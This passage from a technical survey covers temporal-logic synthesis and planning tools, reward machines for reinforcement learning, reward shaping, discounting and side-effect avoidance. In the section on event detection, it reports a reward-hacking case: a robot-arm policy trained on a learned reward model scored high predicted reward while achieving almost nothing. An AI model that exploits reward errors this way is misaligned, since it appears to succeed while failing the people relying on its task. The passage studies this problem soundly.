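where *house* means that the truck is heading for the house and *home* that the customer is there. If the customer moves about at random, the truck can keep driving to the house and will eventually succeed. If the customer watches the truck and always goes to the other address, it never will. Nothing obliges an opponent to let each outcome occur infinitely often, which is why a strong-cyclic plan is no solution here. Synthesis needs a strong one.

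The usual method translates the formula into a deterministic automaton and solves the game on it backwards. As *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes, the solver starts with the accepting states and repeatedly adds states from which the program can force a move into the set. The program can win if the initial state is in the final set. This takes time polynomial in the size of the automaton, but the automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

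Camacho, Baier and colleagues (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis as Planning*, turned the game into a FOND problem. Their tool, SynKit, starts from a nondeterministic automaton, which is only exponential in the worst case. Each round of the translated problem has three stages:

1. Uncertain actions set the environment's variables, one at a time.
2. The planner chooses which automaton moves to make. Each choice rules out moves that would need conflicting values for the program's variables.
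3. Bookkeeping actions update the automaton and start the next round.

The specification is realizable exactly when this problem has a strong plan. The planner still has to track sets of automaton states, but it creates a set only when the search reaches it, and it can leave out states that do not matter to the plan.

SynKit can also prove that a specification is impossible. It swaps the players and looks for an environment strategy that keeps the formula false after every round. In the parcel game, that strategy is "go wherever the truck is not heading". This strategy is called a certificate of unrealizability, and it shows the user what defeats the specification. No earlier LTLf tool produced one. The environment has to keep the formula false indefinitely, so SynKit reuses the artificial "end or carry on" outcome and calls a strong-cyclic planner. Only the artificial outcome has to be fair,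 so SynKit does not need to assume that the program plays fairly.

### SynKit against Syft

The rival tool was Syft, the first implementation of LTLf synthesis, which represents the deterministic automaton in compressed form. The standard benchmarks were too easy on finite traces, so Camacho and colleagues randomly combined one to six of them to make 100 problems of each size. Most were unrealizable, and none of the realizable ones combined more than two benchmarks.

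SynKit has to split large formulas, as the 2006 compiler does. With either of its two splitting methods alone, it solved fewer problems than Syft, especially among the larger ones. With both methods in parallel, it solved more of the large problems than Syft. This comparison somewhat favors SynKit, because the parallel version runs four searches, with each method looking for both a winning strategy and a certificate. Each tool solved some problems the other didn't, and running SynKit and Syft together gave the best coverage. Camacho and colleagues concede that SynKit was "not competitive" with Syft on speed, since Syft usually answered within seconds. They attribute part of the gap to the planner they used, myND, and suggest faster ones.

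The automata in these tests grew about linearly with the formula, and planning time grew roughly quadratically until the problems became large. In the worst case, however, the time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the formula's size, because LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. For n = 5 that is about four billion, and for n = 6 about 18 billion billion. In *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016), Baier, Camacho and colleagues had argued that a single exponential was enough, but the same four researchers give the doubly exponential result in the SynKit paper. Starting from a smaller automaton does not avoid the double exponential, because planning for uncertain outcomes adds an exponential of its own.

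The difficulty comes more from the goal than from the domain. In *Towards a Unified View of AI Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2019) showed that, for a fixed temporal goal, computation time grows with the size of the domain no faster than in ordinary FOND planning, which is singly exponential. A more complicated goal formula adds a second exponential. They also showed that goals written with PDDL3's operators avoid it, so the restrictions that Gerevini and Long imposed for the 2006 competition have a computational benefit here too.

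### Strong plans for temporal goals

SynKit's world consists only of variables that the two players set. In *Strong Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning with LTL and LTLf Goals*, Camacho and McIlraith (2019) returned to ordinary planning domains and looked for plans that work without assuming fairness. For finite traces, they simply kept the 2017 compilation and gave the result to a planner that searches for strong plans.

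On infinite traces that substitution fails, because some nondeterministic Büchi automata have no deterministic equivalent. Camacho and McIlraith instead used universal co-Büchi automata, which accept a trace if every possible sequence of moves visits certain marked states only finitely often. The compilation counts these visits and forbids more than k of them, starting with k = 1 and raising it until the planner finds a solution. For a patrol goal, k is essentially how long the robot may go without completing its task.

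The Waldo results show the cost:

| Rooms | k needed | Planning time, infinite traces | Planning time, finite traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8.2 s | 0.19 s |
| 20 | 13 | 84 s | 0.38 s |
| 30 | 18 | 448 s | 0.61 s |
| 40 | 23 | over 30 minutes | 0.65 s |

Every ten extra rooms add five to k, which matches the longer walk between the two rooms where Waldo can appear. The older strong-cyclic method scaled much better on the infinite problems, so assuming fairness saves much computation where the assumption is reasonable.

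### LTLf synthesis in 2025 and 2026

Deterministic automata are still central to the field. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) presents the reduction to a game on such an automaton as standard, and Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, call building the automaton the primary challenge. Their solver splits large conjunctions into parts and combines them while it solves the game, discarding what it no longer needs. SynKit similarly split formulas and created sets of automaton states on demand. Li and colleagues report solving a notable number of problems that other leading solvers could not.

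Other work extends the task itself. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) covers programs that cannot observe all of the environment's variables. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) introduces the first synthesis tool for two languages that use finite-trace formulas to describe infinite behaviour. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) develops methods for one of these languages.

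### What "correct by construction" covers

SynKit won the best demonstration prize at the 2018 planning conference, and the University of Toronto's news service interviewed McIlraith and Camacho about it. In Haikara's *U of T experts in AI explore a classical problem* (2018), McIlraith points out that two people can clear up a misunderstanding by talking. With a controller for a nuclear power plant or an autonomous car, she says, "it really matters that the system understands what we're asking it to do". LTL helps because each formula has exactly one meaning. According to the article, the synthesised program is also correct by construction, so every run satisfies the user's LTL statements.

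That guarantee is valuable, but it covers only the formula. One of the article's examples is an instruction to switch off the lights when nobody is in the room. Written as □(¬someone → ¬light), it is unambiguous, but a program that never switches the lights on satisfies it. The user presumably also wanted light when somebody was there, but the formula does not require it. Certificates of unrealizability help when a specification requires too much, but they cannot be used to detect one that requires too little, because such a specification is realizable and the tool returns a program.

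The guarantee also depends on the model. If the variable *someone* comes from a motion sensor, a person reading quietly may end up in the dark even though the program has met its specification. In planning, the model lists the possible outcomes of each action. A strong plan for the parcels covers an unanswered door if the model lists that outcome, but not a theft from the truck that the model omits. Camacho and McIlraith's planners are given this description of the world, whereas a reinforcement learning agent usually isn't.

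## What carried over into reward machines, and what did not?

A reinforcement learning agent learns what its actions do by trying them. After each step, it observes the resulting state and receives a number, the reward. From this experience it learns a policy that maximizes its expected total reward. A reward at step n usually counts for only γⁿ⁻¹ of its value, where the discount factor γ is a number such as 0.9.

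The standard model of the environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The parcel task breaks this assumption if the state records only the truck's position and fuel, because delivering the regular parcel should earn a reward only if the priority parcel was delivered earlier. A reward that depends on history is called non-Markovian.

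Writing such rewards in temporal logic predates McIlraith's work on planning. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) credit Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, who attached rewards to past-tense formulas in 1996, and Thiébaux and colleagues, who used a logic called $FLTL in 2006. Fahiem Bacchus also co-wrote TLPLAN and HPLAN-P.

### The parcel automaton as a reward machine

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards. It has a finite set of states U, an initial state u₀, a set of terminal states and a set P of event symbols. Two functions define its behaviour: δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next machine state and δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward, where σ ⊆ P is the set of events that are true at that step. A separate labelling function L works out σ from what happens in the environment. In the fuller definition in *LTL and Beyond*, the output can be a whole reward function of the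 state and action, but a single number is enough for the parcels:

| Machine state | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (waiting for the priority delivery) | low | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | p, not low | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (waiting for the regular delivery) | low | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | r, not low | u₂ | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The episode ends in state u₂ or *failed*. Otherwise, a literal translation of the formula would give a reward of 1 at every step for as long as the finished trace still satisfied it. Camacho and colleagues faced this problem in a coffee-fetching example and added a clause to the formula so that the agent could not collect the reward twice.

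The idea that carried over most directly is Baier and McIlraith's 2006 technique of adding the automaton's state to the planner's description of the world, which turned a goal about the whole trace into a goal about the last state. With a reward machine, the agent observes the pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's. This makes the reward Markovian again, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply.

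Unlike the automata in the 2006 compiler, a reward machine must be deterministic, because it has to output a single reward. The compiler could have u₀ and u₁ active at the same time and track each with its own fact. Separate facts also let it split a list of errands into small automata. *LTL and Beyond* instead takes the product of the automata for separately rewarded errands, so each extra errand can double the size of the reward machine.

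### Subgoals became policies

TLPLAN pruned its search using progression, which rewrites a formula step by step. In *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) use progression to divide tasks into subtasks. Before training starts, they progress every task through every possible combination of events. Each distinct formula that results is a subtask, and the agent learns a separate policy for it. In the parcel task, for example, the subtask that remains after the priority delivery is "deliver the regular parcel without running low". Any other task that progresses to the same formula shares that policy.

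The method, LPOPL, accepts only co-safe formulas, which a finite trace can satisfy regardless of what follows. "Never run low" is not co-safe, because the fuel could still run low after any finite trace, so the fuel condition has to become "do not run low until the parcels are delivered".

The experiments used ten crafting tasks in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, such as collecting wood and grass and using a workbench to make a bed. The researchers tested on five random maps and five adversarial ones. They chose the adversarial maps from 1,000 random maps as those where completing each subtask by the shortest route gave the worst overall result. Each algorithm trained three times per map for 100,000 steps. The strongest competing method was a hierarchical one that learned one skill per event, such as "get wood", and a controller to choose among them.

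LPOPL converged to the best solution on all ten tasks, while the hierarchical method converged to a worse one, especially on the adversarial maps. LPOPL learned about as fast at the start, even though it was training 27 policies and the hierarchical method only 8. When Toro Icarte and colleagues removed unnecessary ordering from the tasks, the best achievable reward rose by 8%, a gain that an approach limited to fixed sequences could not have achieved. They add that the experiments don't show whether LPOPL would still perform better in more complex environments. Their proof that LPOPL finds optimal policies covers only the version that stores values in a table, not the neural-network version used in the tests.

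The slides for McIlraith's talk *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) list the planning papers of 2006 to 2017 as past work behind reward machines. The talk also illustrates the hierarchical method's weakness with an agent that must bring coffee to an office. One coffee machine is seven steps away, but the best route goes to another, which is ten steps from the agent and three from the office. An agent using a skill trained only to get coffee quickly goes to the nearer machine and misses the best route.

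The same four researchers introduced reward machines themselves in a follow-up paper published the same year, *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, QRM, learns one table of values Qᵢ(s, a) for each machine state uᵢ. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. For every uᵢ, QRM looks up the reward rᵢ that the machine would have paid from there and the state uⱼ it would have moved to, and then updates

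Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qⱼ(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate. If the truck delivers the regular parcel too early, as in trace B, it earns nothing in u₀. But the same step would have earned 1 in u₁, so the truck still learns how to do the second half of the job. The planners had no use for such a trick, since they could read the effects of a delivery off the action's description.

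*LTL and Beyond* then made the reward machine a common format. It translates several finite-trace and past-tense temporal logics, regular expressions and part of the programming language Golog into deterministic automata and then into reward machines, so the same learning algorithm works for all of them. For LTLf, it lists the 2006 compiler among the available translation tools. Jorge Baier, who wrote that compiler with McIlraith, also worked on FL-AT, the 2020 system that implements the new translations.

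### Heuristics became reward shaping, and lost their sense of direction

An agent that gets no reward until both parcels are delivered may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the best policies stay the same if each extra reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. In 2017, Camacho, Chen, Sanner and McIlraith applied this form of shaping to rewards written in LTL, for MDPs with known probabilities. One of their choices for Φ counted the automaton moves still needed for acceptance.

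Camacho and colleagues extended the idea to reward machines in 2019. They compute the value each machine state would have if the agent could make any event happen at will, an assumption about as optimistic as FF's relaxed problem. With γ = 0.9, u₁ has value 1, u₀ has value 0.9, and the two end states have value 0. The potential Φ is the negative of these values. The truck then receives a reward of 0.09 for each step it stays in u₀ and 0.1 for each step it stays in u₁, and the reward for the final delivery is 2 instead of 1.

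Running low also earns 0.9 from u₀ or 1 from u₁, but the truck loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. Shaping raises every policy's total by exactly 0.9, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Over 30 runs per domain, this shaping clearly sped up QRM in two grid worlds. It did not help in the third, a continuous domain where the agent used neural networks, and the researchers had no explanation.

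A more basic limitation of the shaping is that the truck earns the same 0.09 whether it drives towards the address or away from it. FF's estimate falls as the truck gets closer, because FF uses the action descriptions to calculate how much driving remains. Reward shaping kept the part of the heuristic that came from the automaton but lost the part that came from these descriptions.

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, recover some of the missing part by learning it. From a fixed set of recorded behaviour, their agent learns one value function for each event and one for its negation, which estimate how close a state is to making that event true or false. It then combines them. For a machine state u, the estimate is the highest value, over all moves out of u, of

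V(◇φ, s) · (r + γ v(u′)),

where φ is the condition for the move, r its reward and v(u′) the worth of the next machine state. An "and" takes the lowest value among its parts and an "or" the highest. Suppose the value for "deliver the priority parcel" rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as the truck turns into the right street, and fuel is no problem. The estimate in u₀ then rises from 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to 0.72, so the truck gets credit for the turn.

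They compared this with the 2019 style of shaping on a grid world and a simulated robot arm with boxes and drawers. The scores are averages over five training runs:

| Task | Learned shaping | Shaping from the machine state only | No shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three coloured triangles in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Visit three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
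| Lift the red box and hold it | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the green box, then lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

In the grid world, the agent comes across the relevant events by chance, and the older shaping is nearly as good. A robot arm moving at random almost never picks up a box, so the reward machine stays in its first state and gives no guidance.

### Discounting rewards haste

The learner's objective also differs from the planner's. Suppose the truck can follow either of two policies. The rushed policy skips refuelling and finishes at step 5 with probability 0.8, but otherwise runs out of fuel. The careful policy refuels and always finishes at step 10.

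| Discount factor | Rushed | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.9⁴ = 0.525 | 0.9⁹ = 0.387 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 × 0.99⁴ = 0.768 | 0.99⁹ = 0.914 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has learned the optimal policy runs out of fuel one time in five. A strong plan rules out that risk because it must reach the goal whatever the outcomes of its actions. QRM's guarantee of optimality doesn't rule it out, because the rushed policy is optimal for the discounted reward.

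Raising the discount factor above about 0.956 gives the careful policy the higher expected return in this example, but the threshold depends on the environment. If the careful route took 28 steps, the rushed policy would have the higher return even at 0.99, by 0.768 to 0.762. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general result. For some specifications on infinite traces, no discounted reward function, with any discount factor, ensures in every environment that the policy with the highest expected return is the one most likely to satisfy the specification. This holds even for rewards that depend on history, including those defined by reward machines.

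A penalty for running low is the obvious fix, but someone has to choose its size. If the rushed truck runs dry at step 5 and is penalized 1, it still scores slightly higher, 0.394 to 0.387. Gerevini and Long had the same difficulty with the weights in PDDL3.

Two other repairs avoid the guesswork. If the deadline is fixed, the machine can give reward only at the deadline. Finishing early then brings no advantage, and the careful policy scores higher at any discount factor, but the delayed reward slows learning. The second repair is eventual discounting, which discounts only visits to accepting states and not the steps between them. The two policies then score 0.8 and 1. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) prove a bound on how far this method can fall short of the highest probability of success. The bound is zero for a task like the parcels, where a failed trace never reaches an accepting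 state.

They nevertheless use ordinary discounting for their own agent. Eventual discounting gives a truck the same score whether it delivers in ten steps or ten thousand, and they argue that people often prefer a faster policy with a slightly lower chance of success. That preference is reasonable for parcel delivery, but it is a poor reason to relax a condition that the user meant as a strict requirement. A single discounted number can't distinguish the two cases.

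Q-learning, the method behind QRM, is guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. That includes actions that empty the truck's tank, even if the agent eventually learns to avoid them. A planner can rule out those actions before the truck leaves the depot.

### Someone has to detect the events

A reward machine responds only to the events its labelling function reports. In planning, the facts are part of the problem description, but a robot has to infer them from camera images or other sensor readings and may be wrong. In an example from *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a robot must dig up gold and then go to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from fool's gold. If it mistakes fool's gold for gold, the reward machine moves to its next state and the robot heads to the depot with nothing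 of value.

The 2025 method that learns the shaping also learns the detectors. Li, Klassen and colleagues train a classifier on recordings labelled with the events that occurred, and the agent then computes its own rewards for any reward machine that uses those events. The agent learned to pick up three boxes in turn, although no recording showed the arm handling more than one box.

They also trained a model to predict the reward for each whole task, without separate events. On the robot arm, the resulting policy earned high predicted reward but close to zero true reward. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits errors in its reward. Building rewards from events reduced the problem in these tests, but the researchers acknowledge that the events can be ambiguous. People or software also have to label the recordings, and the experiments used a hand-written function for this.

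*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, 2026) presents a method for learning the reward machine itself from unreliable event reports. Agents using the learned machines performed about as well as agents using handcrafted ones.

### What a learner can guarantee

The planners in the previous section could handle goals that never end, such as patrolling a room forever. Reward machines built from finite-trace formulas do not, in general, cover such goals. According to *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025), methods for full LTL use a kind of Büchi automaton that closely resembles a reward machine but needs its own discounting scheme, because acceptance depends on visiting certain states infinitely often.

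Learning also has a limit that no choice of automaton removes. Under a common standard for learning algorithms, the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the policy must very probably be close to the best after a number of trials that depends only on the size of the environment and the accuracy and confidence required. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain why no algorithm can offer this guarantee even for "eventually reach the goal".

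Suppose a truck can wait at one door or leave for another, with no way back. One door opens once in a million tries on average, and the other never opens. The truck will eventually get through if it keeps trying the door that can open, but after a thousand training tries at each, the two doors will almost certainly look identical. More training doesn't solve the problem in general, because the true rate could always be lower still. A FOND planner can choose correctly because its model specifies which door can open, and under the fairness assumption it needs no other information.

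PAC guarantees become possible again if a fixed number of steps decides whether the trace satisfies the formula, or if the agent knows a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for the weaker guarantee of optimality in the limit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls LTL guarantees for continuous states and actions an open problem.

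The Toronto group's recent papers extend reward machines in other directions. An ordinary reward machine has finitely many states, so if there is no limit on the number of crates, it cannot check that a truck has collected one empty crate for every full one it delivered. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written with researchers in the Netherlands, adds a stack, a memory that can grow as needed. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) covers settings where several agents pursue extended tasks and their interests only partly agree. Neither extension removes the door problem, which comes from not knowing the environment's probabilities.

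### From preferences to side effects

Whether a program plans or learns, its formula may leave out something that matters. The parcel formula, for example, doesn't cover where the truck parks. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), by Toryn Klassen, McIlraith, Muise and Jarvis Xu, addresses this problem in planning. In his annotated list of papers, Klassen traces negative side effects to objectives that leave out some of the things a system should not do. One remedy in the 2022 paper is to look for plans that don't interfere with the possible goals or plans of other agents.

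A person's plan can fail while her goal remains achievable. If the truck blocks a neighbour's driveway, she can't drive to work as planned, but she can still get there if she can catch a bus. In that case, a planner that protects only her goal may park there, while one that protects her plan has to find another space.

The approach draws on the group's work on preferences. An earlier workshop version explains how the approach relates to soft goals, which a plan should achieve if possible but may leave unmet. In the parcel example, "the neighbour can still get to work" could be a soft goal alongside the two deliveries. The planner would then choose a plan that also lets the neighbour get to work if one exists, and could still deliver the parcels if none does.

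This reuse depends on a model that includes the driveway and the neighbour. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise discuss how planning with a learned model may increase the risk of side effects, but also suggest that learned models may have features that help reduce it. *Be Considerate* (2022), by Alamdari, Klassen, Toro Icarte and McIlraith, extends the concern for other agents to reinforcement learning.
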